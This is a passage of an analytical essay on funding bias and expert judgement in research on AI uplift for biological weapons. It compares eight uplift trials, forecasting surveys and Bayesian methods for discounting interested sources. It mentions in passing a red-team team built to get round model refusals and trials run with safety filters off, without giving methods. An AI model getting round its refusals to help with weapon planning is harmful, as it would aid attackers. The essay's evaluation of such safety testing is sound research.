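Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but it often doesn't happen. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found ties for 42 percent of the 227 social media articles whose authors declared no competing interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 2024 paper on how evidence should guide AI regulation did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, one of whom was Meta's vice president of AI research. In a smaller case, the MIT ransomware paper did not mention Siegel's place on a vendor's advisory board.

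But full disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had looked at the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The second group suggested higher values. When the experimenters told the volunteers about that incentive, the advisers raised their suggestions further. The volunteers allowed for the bias, but by too little, and their estimates were worse than when the conflict was not disclosed.

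Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons why the advisers went further. Advisers who expect their advice to be discounted may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel free to act in their own interest because the other person has been warned.

Sunita Sah, with Loewenstein and Cain, later found that disclosure can put pressure on the people receiving advice. People chose between two lotteries after hearing from an adviser who would gain if they picked the worse one. When the adviser disclosed this, people trusted the advice less but followed it more, partly because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could choose in private. In other work, Sah and Loewenstein found that disclosure rules helped when advisers could decline the conflict of interest, because many did so to avoid having to disclose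 it.

Some of this applies to experts on uplift. A senator's aide reading a RAND report alone feels no need to spare the author's feelings, but might in a meeting with an expert who opens by naming a funder. The finding about inadequate discounting is more concerning. A reader who learns that Coefficient Giving or Anthropic funded a study still doesn't know how far to adjust its estimate, and may adjust too little or dismiss the study entirely.

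Asking experts to reason more carefully has also had disappointing results. Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants used a method designed for intelligence analysts, listing rival explanations in a table and marking each piece of evidence for or against them. The method didn't significantly change their ratings or the evidence they stressed. In earlier experiments that Otzipka and Volbert describe, telling people to consider both sides didn't help either. Nobody seems to have tested Kunda's remedy, imagining the opposite result, on experts with an employer.

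### Accepting a study before its results exist

A registered report is a safeguard aimed at the journal rather than the expert. The researchers submit their question and method, reviewers criticise the plan, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. A dull result then can't prevent publication, and the researchers can't easily change the question afterwards to suit the data.

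*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers, looking at the first hypothesis each one tested. The data supported that hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

If the true success rate were 44 percent and selective publication were the only problem with ordinary journals, they would have to print all 44 successes from every 100 studies and only about two of the 56 failures to reach 96 percent. The gap probably has several causes. Scheel and colleagues think that registered reports reduce both selective publication and the practices that produce false positives. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, or to retest someone else's, which would lower the success rate of registered reports even if ordinary papers were unbiased.

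Most of these psychologists presumably had no sponsor who cared how the study came out. But they needed publications, and journals preferred positive results. This apparently distorted the psychology literature more than drug companies distort the literature on their drugs, although the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. Anyone who looks only at funders could miss a bigger problem.

Registered reports would suit uplift trials because sceptics and worried experts both have reasons to reinterpret results they dislike. They could agree in advance that a certain task is a fair test and that, say, a ten-point difference in success rates would matter. However, review takes time, and fewer people will be interested in a trial of a model that its developer has since replaced. Some of the plan may also need to stay secret as an information hazard, though reviewers can read a confidential version.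 A registered report also can't correct a biased choice of question.

### From drugs and trials to uplift

The forensic findings apply best to work in which an expert scores something by judgement and knows what the employer hopes to hear. Some uplift studies depend on such work, for example when specialists grade volunteers' attack plans. An easy remedy is to keep graders from knowing who is paying or which plans came from volunteers with an AI system. Counting how many volunteers grew a healthy cell culture leaves less room for allegiance, much as the Static-99R did in Murrie's experiment.

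The Cochrane ratios should not be applied to AI uplift research. Lundh and colleagues could calculate them because it is clear which result a drug company wants, and because thousands of trials address roughly the same question. An AI developer can benefit from a finding of either high or low uplift, and there are too few uplift trials to calculate a meaningful ratio. Uplift trials also have no agreed measure of success. One study can report accuracy, completeness, speed and the number of people who finish, and a researcher who prefers one result could emphasise whichever measure supports it. Bias in uplift research might be larger than in medicine because of this flexibility, or smaller because there are hostile critics on both sides, and the medical evidence doesn't show which.

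A foundation also differs from a drug company in that it has no product whose sales depend on the answer, and it usually leaves the design, analysis and writing to the people it funds. Most of the routes to bias that Sismondo describes therefore don't apply to it, though they do apply to a developer that tests its own model and publishes the result. A foundation's money could still bias researchers. Murrie's experts leaned towards an employer they had met for 15 minutes, even though the other side would have paid them the same. A researcher who has depended on a foundation's grants for five years, and has read on its website what it worries about, may well be influenced more. But the foundation's researchers aren't hired to help win a case, and nobody has tested whether the effect occurs without that goal.

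Someone could test whether funding sways expert judgement of AI uplift by having biosecurity experts review the same anonymous study, each told at random that either a safety foundation or an AI company was paying for the review. Murrie and Boccaccini's whole project cost the US National Science Foundation $125,622, which is small next to the grants in dispute. It would be hard to find experts who haven't heard of the earlier experiment. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that he and Murrie doubted their own participants would ever believe them again.

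## Whether study results and forecasts follow the interests behind them

If funding determined the results of uplift studies, trials backed by people who fear AI would show much more uplift than trials backed by people who want AI left alone. Eight biology studies published between early 2024 and spring 2026 allow a rough check of this. Each compared people who had AI models with people who didn't, which the 2023 papers that 1a3orn criticised did not do.

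The two earliest studies tested models from 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams planned an attack on paper and specialists scored the plans. According to the certification company AI CERTs, plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale than plans written without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. For OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with the internet alone.

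In 2025 Anthropic asked novices to plan how to acquire a weapon, and in 2026 it tested 33 biologists with doctorates as part of its assessment of Mythos Preview. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who warned the Senate about engineered pandemics, published a study in March 2025 in which trained biologists tried to foresee the dangers of something unfamiliar to them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems to solve at a computer.

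Only two of the eight studies took place in a laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gave ten novices a routine task with harmless bacteria. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at a nonprofit called Active Site.

| Study | Who ran it, and with whose money | What would suit the backer | Task and people | Main result | Summary by those who ran it |
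|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | RAND, which received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 | Danger | Attack plans on paper; 45 people, in teams | Slightly lower scores with AI; not significant | No measurable change in risk |
| OpenAI, 2024 | The developer itself | Either: a powerful model or a safe one | Written answers; 50 biologists, 50 students | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students; not significant | At most a mild uplift, not conclusive |
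| Anthropic, 2025 | The developer itself | Either | Written plans; small groups of novices | Scores 2.53 times as high with AI | One reason for stricter safeguards |
| Esvelt, 2025 | A prominent warner | Danger | Written predictions; trained biologists | Slightly worse with AI; not significant | Models may become dangerous in stages |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | A US government laboratory | Either: a case for biodefence, or for leaving AI alone | Laboratory work; 10 novices | Slightly better with AI; not significant | Some sign of help |
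| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Active Site, with grants from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | Mixed: developers and a biosecurity funder | Laboratory work; 153 novices | 5.2 percent finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6 percent without; not significant | No substantial increase in completion, but a modest benefit |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Scale AI and SecureBio; no outside funder acknowledged | Danger, which creates demand for testing | Computer tasks; 57 novices | Accuracy over 17 percent with AI, about 5 percent without | Substantial uplift |
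| Anthropic, 2026 | The developer itself | Either | Written protocols; 33 biologists | Average score 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without | Significant help, but no fully workable plan |

RAND's grants were for broader work, so they show a possible interest in the answer and not who paid for this trial.

Study results don't closely follow the interests of the people behind them. Esvelt had helped to write both of the 2023 exercises that 1a3orn criticized, and a large effect would have vindicated him. But the biologists in his study did slightly worse with AI, partly because the models misled them with made-up facts. He still titled the paper *Foundation Models May Exhibit Staged Progression in Novel CBRN Threat Disclosure*, which presents the result as an early stage of something worse. RAND found no benefit from AI either. However, Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to AI developers,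 and SecureBio found a result that suits their interests.

The developers' results fit the charge against them better, since people did better with AI in all three of their trials. Anthropic also reported in 2025 that biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task when they had its Claude Opus 4.5 model. But high uplift also creates burdens for a developer. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2025 results with novices contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

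### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues produced the best evidence so far on the dispute over tacit knowledge. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that used harmless materials to represent the steps of building a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The trial filled much of the gap that Peppin and colleagues had found in the evidence on the practical stages of an attack.

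The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four participants with AI did, compared with five without it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The funders had some influence. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder of biosecurity work, each had a seat on a board that advised on the design and authorised publication. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers also helped. According to the paper, the funders had no authority over how the researchers designed or ran the trial, but a suspicious reader could object that they had a say in whether the results were published. However, an industry consortium and a biosecurity charity would probably have hoped for different answers. The researchers also registered their main question publicly before the work began, and the staff who measured the samples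 didn't know which group had produced them. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task to match what their own staff could achieve. They made this change before they knew whose results it would help.

The trial was too small for its main question because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent.

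Suppose 100 teams each ran this trial. If AI doubles the odds of success, 64 would report no significant difference, compared with at least 95 if AI makes no difference. That result is therefore only about one and a half times as likely when AI is useless as when it doubles the odds, and a reader who began undecided between the two should remain nearly as undecided. RAND's trial had fewer participants, and because they worked in teams, it had even fewer plans. Los Alamos had ten participants. None of these results is good evidence that AI doesn't help.

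Small trials with exciting results, by contrast, can overstate an effect. With few participants, a difference has to be large to stand out from chance, so the differences that do are often partly luck. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 came from small groups, and a repeat with 150 people could easily give a smaller or larger number.

An inconclusive result can still rule out a large effect. Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had already estimated how much uplift would be worrying in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He considered a case in which AI enabled another 10 out of every 100 people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, though the second figure could plausibly be anything from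 0.15 to 13 percent. A standard calculation from the trial's counts puts the true effect of AI between 10 percentage points fewer successes and 7 points more. A gain of 10 points lies just outside that range, even though the trial's core tasks were easier than making influenza. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the gain that Righetti had worried about, though it provides little evidence on whether AI doubled a beginner's small chance of success.

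Participants with AI did do better on most of the smaller measures. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 percent of them kept a cell culture going, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and participants with AI thought less of AI in the eighth week than in the second.

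The abstract by Righetti and the other researchers includes both the result a sceptic could quote, four successes against five, and the one a worried expert could quote, 21 steps out of 22. The day after the paper's date, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a piece in which one of the researchers wrote that the trial had led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. Higher estimates would have made METR's work seem more urgent.

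### What a score on a test measures

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it. That figure is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, and it makes a large improvement sound larger. Someone who gets 5 questions in 100 right has odds of 5 to 95, and someone who gets 17 right has odds of 17 to 83, which are about four times as high. But 17 right answers are only 3.4 times as many as 5.

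The abstract also omits the number of participants. Ten people with no scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. Ten people answering many questions provide more information than they would by attempting one task each, but they may not be typical of novices, and some participants had experience testing language models.

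One of the eight tests was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the source of many claims that AI now knows more virology than virologists. According to OODAloop, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on it, while virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities. Compared with each virologist on questions from that person's speciality, o3 did better than 94 percent of them.

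The marking makes these gaps look wider than they would on an ordinary exam. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person scores only by picking every true one and no false ones. If a question has six statements and a virologist judges each correctly 78 percent of the time, the chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 22 percent. To score 43.8 percent, o3 would need to judge about 87 percent of statements correctly. In Zhang's study, novices' scores rose from 5 percent without AI to 28 percent with it. On the same assumptions, they went from judging 61 percent of statements correctly to 81 percent, where guessing would get 50 percent.

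Those percentages are only illustrations, because real questions vary in length and mistakes within a question probably go together. Strict marking is defensible because it stops people from scoring by luck and because one wrong step can ruin an experiment. But it also gives a larger ratio than counting statements does, so a person who wanted a large ratio would choose it. Even if SecureBio had no such motive, its choice still makes uplift look dramatic.

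On one virology task, AI made no clear difference. People without it averaged 58 percent, and those with it averaged 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this gave people the help that AI would otherwise have provided. The result is shaky because they accidentally left a section out of the instructions and some models refused to help. If they are right, though, part of the uplift on such tasks comes from finding the right document quickly, which matters less for an attacker who already has it.

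### Backers or designs

Hong's trial and Zhang's study both tested beginners, used many of the same 2025 models, and were published in February 2026. SecureBio staff helped with both. Jasper Götting was an author of Zhang's paper and served on the committee that decided which of Hong's participants had attended often enough to count in one of the analyses. Zhang's study found a large effect, while Hong's found no clear effect. The obvious difference is that Zhang's participants worked at a computer and Hong's worked in a laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a comparison from the University of Virginia, called the two studies the most rigorous attempts yet to ground the debate in evidence. Its subtitle describes both as randomised trials, but the ten people who did most of the tests in Zhang's study alternated between conditions instead of being randomly assigned.

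The age of the models also matters. The two studies of 2023 models found no significant uplift, while most later computer-based tests found large uplift. The exception, Esvelt's, appeared before o3 and Claude Opus 4 came out.

Training probably affects how much people gain from AI, but it is less clear whether it increases or reduces the gain. In OpenAI's study, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, perhaps because they asked better questions and noticed wrong answers. Hong and colleagues think the beginners in their study often couldn't tell when a model was wrong. Models frequently gave them incorrect DNA sequences for one task, and the AI group ordered materials sooner but did not order the right ones more often. None of the eight studies put trained biologists in a laboratory with AI, so none measured laboratory uplift for the people who may be best placed to use it.

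Model refusals do not fully explain why study results differ. They hampered some of RAND's teams, and AI CERTs reports that the best plan came from a team set up to get round them. But Hong found little uplift even with the safety filters off, while Zhang found a lot with the ordinary safeguards in place.

Eight studies are too few to separate all these influences, because they differ in six ways: setting, training, refusals, the age of the models, the measure of success and the backer. Even if each of these had only two options, there would be 64 combinations, most of which no study has covered. The pattern fits the view that study design matters more than funding, but a few more trials could overturn it.

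Money can also influence a study's design. Righetti's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new leading models during it. According to METR, developers usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. They will therefore test people at a computer rather than in a laboratory. Uplift has so far looked largest in computer-based tests, so the figures developers publish may be alarming simply because they had little time. A university or foundation can wait for laboratory results, which may be reassuring but will describe models people no longer use.

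### From the data to the headline

Some of the slant comes from how people summarize results, and it can favor either side. RAND measured the quality of written plans in its trial, but wrote in its abstract that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. That risk also depends on who attempts an attack and whether they can carry it out, which the trial didn't measure. ITIF then cited the trial to argue against early regulation.

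OpenAI's researchers thought GPT-4 might help experts a little, but none of the differences in their study was statistically significant. One forum post announced in its title that the study had found no effect. DailyAI covered the same result under the opposite headline, *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024), then told readers that it was "not time to panic, yet".

Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their findings on safeguards. Their abstract states that 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. In the body of the paper, the figure is the share who gave no indication of difficulty, according to software that read their written comments, so it would include participants who never mentioned safeguards. From this they conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. They also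 suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, although everyone in the study was working at a computer. Scale AI's web page for the paper describes "a substantial narrowing of the barrier" to expert-level knowledge, which the data support better than they support the claim about tacit skill.

The Virology Capabilities Test was also misreported. OODAloop claimed in its headline that AI had outsmarted virus experts "in the lab", but the test involves no laboratory work.

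Policymakers can't always wait for a trial. On 17 July 2025, three weeks into Hong's experiment, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) predicted that advancing AI was "likely to lower barriers" for people who want to cause harm. That prediction was about future models, so one trial of 2025 models can't refute it. OpenAI had warned a little earlier that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. This warning was more specific about novices and timing, and the first large laboratory trial didn't support it, at least for the models available that summer.

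### Two forecasts that went wrong in opposite directions

Forecasts are a good place to look for bias because forecasters commit to a number before the answer is known. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3 percent. The median expert thought it would be 1.5 percent if AI came to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

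Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. These forecasts were at least five years too late, even though they came from experts whom critics accuse of hyping AI.

A person who wanted to raise the alarm could have exaggerated the fivefold rise in risk while still sounding cautious about timing. But the superforecasters gave similar answers, and few of them are likely to have had careers that depended on biosecurity grants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports a reassuring estimate from the same experts, who thought that safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would bring the risk back down to 0.4 percent even if AI enabled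 half of all non-experts to make influenza.

AI had passed the test, and experts had said that passing it would multiply the risk of a human-caused pandemic by five. Perrigo (2025), in Time's *In the Loop* column, combined the two findings and wrote that such pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year earlier. That is a fair deduction, but it assumes that the experts would give the same answer once the imagined event had happened.

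A later survey suggests that they might not have. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the same institute while the results of Hong's trial were still secret. AI had passed the virology test months before, yet the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The two panels weren't identical, and the safeguards developers had added in the meantime may have reassured people. Still, the experts who were asked to imagine the AI milestone seem to have found it more frightening than those surveyed after it had happened.

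The main purpose of the second survey was to find out what people expected from the trial. This time they overestimated AI.

| Group | Forecast success without AI | Forecast success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Virologists | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Everyone surveyed | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small, so the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

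The virologists expected that 30 percent of beginners could do a virologist's work using only the internet, more than four times the true figure. Their answers don't fit the idea that professional pride makes scientists play down AI, because pride should make virologists doubt that beginners can do their work. Their mistake was mostly about beginners. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double.

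Experts in the field expected AI to take longer to pass a difficult test than it did, and then overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. Neither a wish to alarm people nor a wish to reassure them would explain both mistakes, because the first understated AI's abilities and the second overstated them. It seems more likely that the experts found both questions hard.

They also changed their minds a little when the results came in. Of the 65 who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, nine raised it and 30 kept it the same. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent and the estimates moved closer together, although by then the participants had also seen one another's forecasts.

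Parry and colleagues asked what would happen if the trial were repeated with newer models. The median forecast was that 7 percent of beginners with AI would finish the core tasks in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Those numbers could be too low for the same reason the virology test forecasts were, since the models of late 2026 are far better than the ones Hong's beginners used. They could also be about right if learning to work at a bench takes months no matter who or what is teaching. In its article, METR proposes running such trials every six months, which would show which of these is true soon enough for the answer to be useful.

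## How much to discount a claim from an interested source

Trials have not answered most questions about AI uplift, so readers have to decide how far to believe experts who may gain from the answer. Such experts deserve less weight than disinterested ones, but usually still some. Readers can use probability theory to calculate the discount if they can estimate how often an expert's stake determines what the expert says.

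### One expert's warning

Suppose a reader puts the chance of high uplift at 20 percent. A disinterested expert warns of high uplift 90 percent of the time when uplift is high and 10 percent of the time when it is low, and otherwise says that there is little uplift. Across 3,000 such questions, uplift would be high in 600 and low in 2,400, so the expert would warn correctly 540 times and wrongly 240 times. Since 540 of the 780 warnings would be right, a warning should raise the reader's estimate from 20 to 69 percent.

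A second expert benefits from raising alarm. This expert warns regardless of the evidence two-thirds of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the first. The expert therefore gives 580 correct warnings and 1,680 false ones, so a warning raises the estimate only to about 26 percent.

The warning is still some evidence, because the expert gives it more often when it is true (97 percent of the time) than when it is false (70 percent). *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a paper on partly reliable sources, uses the term "randomizer" for a source that is equally likely to make a report whether it is true or false. Only a randomizer's report should leave the reader's belief unchanged. But even a small bias weakens a warning considerably. An expert who warned regardless just one time in ten would raise the estimate to 54 percent instead of 69.

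If the expert with a stake in alarm says there is little uplift, the estimate falls to about 3 percent, the same as if the disinterested expert had said it. The bias produces only warnings, so a reassurance must be the expert's honest judgment.

### Five warnings and one funder

If five interested experts have independent biases, warnings from all five are much stronger evidence than a warning from one. Together, the five warnings raise the estimate to about 56 percent.

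Suppose instead that one foundation supports all five. There is a two-in-three chance that it influences them all, in which case they all warn, and otherwise they all judge honestly. Five warnings then raise the estimate to only about 24 percent, slightly less than a single warning would. This is because honest experts who are each wrong a tenth of the time would all warn in only 59 percent of the cases where uplift really was high. Complete agreement is therefore evidence that the foundation influenced them, and it raises the probability of that from 67 to 94 percent.

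A single dissenter can change how much the other experts' warnings count. If four experts warn and one says there is little uplift, the effect depends on how the bias spreads. If the foundation biases either all of them or none, the dissent shows that it isn't dictating the answer, so the four warnings count in full and the estimate goes above 99 percent. If the biases are independent, the estimate falls to 9 percent, because only the reassurance is certain to be honest. No real funder has such an all-or-nothing effect, so neither figure is a usable estimate. But readers who don't know how a bias spreads can't learn much from counting the experts on each side. Open Philanthropy's grantees disagree with one another, which is evidence that the funder doesn't dictate their conclusions.

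Agreement between experts can be weak evidence even when nobody is biased. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement adds no evidence, because the follower would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. Goldman proves that the same holds for someone who agrees with the guru only 80 or even 40 percent of the time, as long as they are no more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert could have caught the first one's mistakes, either by doing separate work or by checking the first expert's reasons and looking for objections. The papers that cited the 2023 student exercise without addressing its missing comparison group did neither, so on that point they counted as one source.

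Readers can also discount too much. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence, calculates exactly how much several reports from one source should count. In one case, each report is right 65 percent of the time and the two possible answers start out equally likely. If three reports agree, their answer is 86 percent likely to be right when their errors are independent, but only 65 percent likely when the reports are copies. The reports could carry the same source label in both cases, so a reader who discounted by the label alone would throw away good evidence when the errors were independent. A shared funder is a similar label, and doesn't show that the experts share their errors.

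Economists have found similar difficulties with consulting several advisers. Lahr and Winkelmann (2019) studied advisers who might be honest or might push one answer regardless. A reader would normally give the best-informed advisers more weight, but this also gives more influence to any of them who are pushing an answer. When their motives are uncertain enough, the reader does best to ignore differences in expertise and require a set majority of advisers to agree. Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, found that someone worried about extreme bias may even do better with one expert than with two, because each expert's willingness to reveal information changes when another will also be consulted.

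### The interested sceptic

The same arithmetic applies to an expert who benefits if people think the risk is low, such as a developer of open models. If this expert says "little uplift" two times in three regardless of the evidence, that reassurance lowers the estimate from 20 percent to about 15, while the same statement from a disinterested expert would lower it to 3. A warning from the interested expert would raise the estimate from 20 percent to 69.

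| Chance that uplift is high, starting from 20 percent | Stake in alarm, and warns | Stake in calm, and reassures |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 26 percent | 15 percent |
| Five experts, independent biases | 56 percent | 5 percent |
| Five experts, one shared bias | 24 percent | 16 percent |
| One disinterested expert saying the same | 69 percent | 3 percent |

The discounts are equal, although the percentages make them look unequal. A warning from the interested alarmist multiplies the odds of high uplift by 1.38, and a reassurance from the interested sceptic divides them by 1.38, so a reader who hears both is back at 20 percent. In much of the public argument about uplift, each side says what its critics would predict, and an undecided reader who knew nothing else could reasonably stay undecided.

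Nobody has measured any of the numbers in these calculations. The 20 percent starting point is a guess, and experts haven't agreed on how much uplift counts as high. The 90 percent accuracy is probably too high, given how badly experts forecast the results of both the virology test and the laboratory trial. Nobody knows how often a stake determines what an expert says, or to what extent experts with the same funder share the same bias.

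Medicine offers a starting point. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. If both groups had tested equally good drugs, company funding would have eliminated about 87 percent of the unfavourable conclusions. That is probably too high, because companies may pick more promising drugs to test. There isn't even a rough figure like this for uplift, so a specific discount, such as giving a funded expert's view a third of the weight of an unfunded one's, would be made up. The calculation is more useful for checking whether a reader's discounts are consistent with each other.

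### Why a biased adviser has to be vague

The experts so far have had only two possible statements to choose from. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an adviser with a known bias can credibly report only a rough range, even when free to name any figure.

Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the adviser knows the true value. The reader wants to believe the truth, while the adviser wants the reader to believe a number 10 points above it. If the reader trusted exact figures, the adviser would add 10 to each. The reader would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would then add 20, and soon the reader could learn nothing from exact figures.

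An adviser who wants the reader to guess 10 points too high on a scale of 0 to 100 can still credibly report "below 30" or "above 30". The reader will guess the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "below 30" and 65 for "above 30". If the truth is 25, the adviser wants a guess of 35. "Below 30" misses that by 20 points and "above 30" misses it by 30, so the adviser does better with the honest report. If the truth is 35, the adviser wants a guess of 45, and "above 30" comes closer. The adviser never gains by lying, but the reader learns only which side of 30 the truth is on.

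An adviser with a smaller bias can convey more information. One who wanted to add only 5 points could credibly use three ranges, while one who wanted to add 25 or more could convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that the reader does better as the two sides' preferences get closer.

This may be one reason experts with known sympathies describe uplift as "mild" or "substantial" instead of giving a figure, though honest uncertainty would produce the same words. The model also assumes the reader knows the direction and size of the bias, and people who argue about AI developers don't agree on either.

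People seem to apply some discount without knowing the theory. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, an expert acted like a salesperson and recommended one of two options to someone who could also refuse both. When people knew that the expert earned more from one option, they partly discounted a recommendation for it and were more likely to refuse both. In the earlier jar-of-coins experiment, people also allowed for the adviser's bias, but not enough.

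### Goldman's other clues

Goldman thinks that a layperson choosing between rival experts can use five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what others think of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends much the same list to policymakers.

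Goldman would let a layperson choose between two experts on the basis of their interests only when there is excellent evidence of bias in one, no evidence of it in the other, and no other reason to prefer either. Those conditions seldom hold in the uplift debate, where both sides usually have something at stake. But Goldman also notes that an expert's interests are often among the easiest things for an outsider to find out. An outsider can look up a grant in a minute but would need years of training to judge a virology protocol, which may be why arguments about uplift turn to money so quickly.

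The remaining clues are also imperfect. Outsiders can't assess most of an expert's premises. They can notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, but a polished speaker may only seem to answer them. Credentials are evidence that virologists know about viruses, but virologists greatly overestimated what beginners could do in a laboratory. And when a whole field competes for money, its members may all habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders. Goldman considers this a worse problem than one expert's fee, because it also undermines the evidence from agreement and from other experts' opinions.

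Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have worked out whether an eclipse would occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see who was right. Forecasts about uplift can be checked in the same way when a trial reports its results. Few trials have done so yet, and no camp has earned much trust through its track record so far.

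### Statements against interest

Lawyers and historians give extra credit to a statement against interest, and the calculation partly supports them. When the expert with a stake in alarm says there is little uplift, the reader should believe it as much as if a disinterested expert had said it, but no more. An expert who speaks against their interest is probably sincere but may still be wrong, so such an admission is not close to proof, though people often treat it that way. A null result from a small trial is weak evidence whoever reports it.

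The credit also depends on identifying the interest correctly. A reader who mistakes an interested sceptic for an interested alarmist will lower the estimate to 3 percent after that person's reassurance, when it should fall only to 15 percent. This mistake is easy to make with AI developers and established security vendors, which can gain from either answer.

An expert can also make a concession to look honest. Suppose the interested alarmist warns regardless of the evidence six times in ten, offers a reassurance for show one time in ten, and judges honestly the other three. A reassurance then lowers the estimate only to about 8 percent. Publishing a null result can protect a researcher's reputation in the same way, because it shows a willingness to publish unwelcome findings and makes the researcher's next alarming finding more credible. Researchers can also soften a null result with their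 interpretation, as Esvelt did by presenting his as an early stage of something worse. This doesn't mean that Esvelt's result was for show, and readers can accept the numbers in full while still discounting the interpretation.

### Withholding a product and other costly signals

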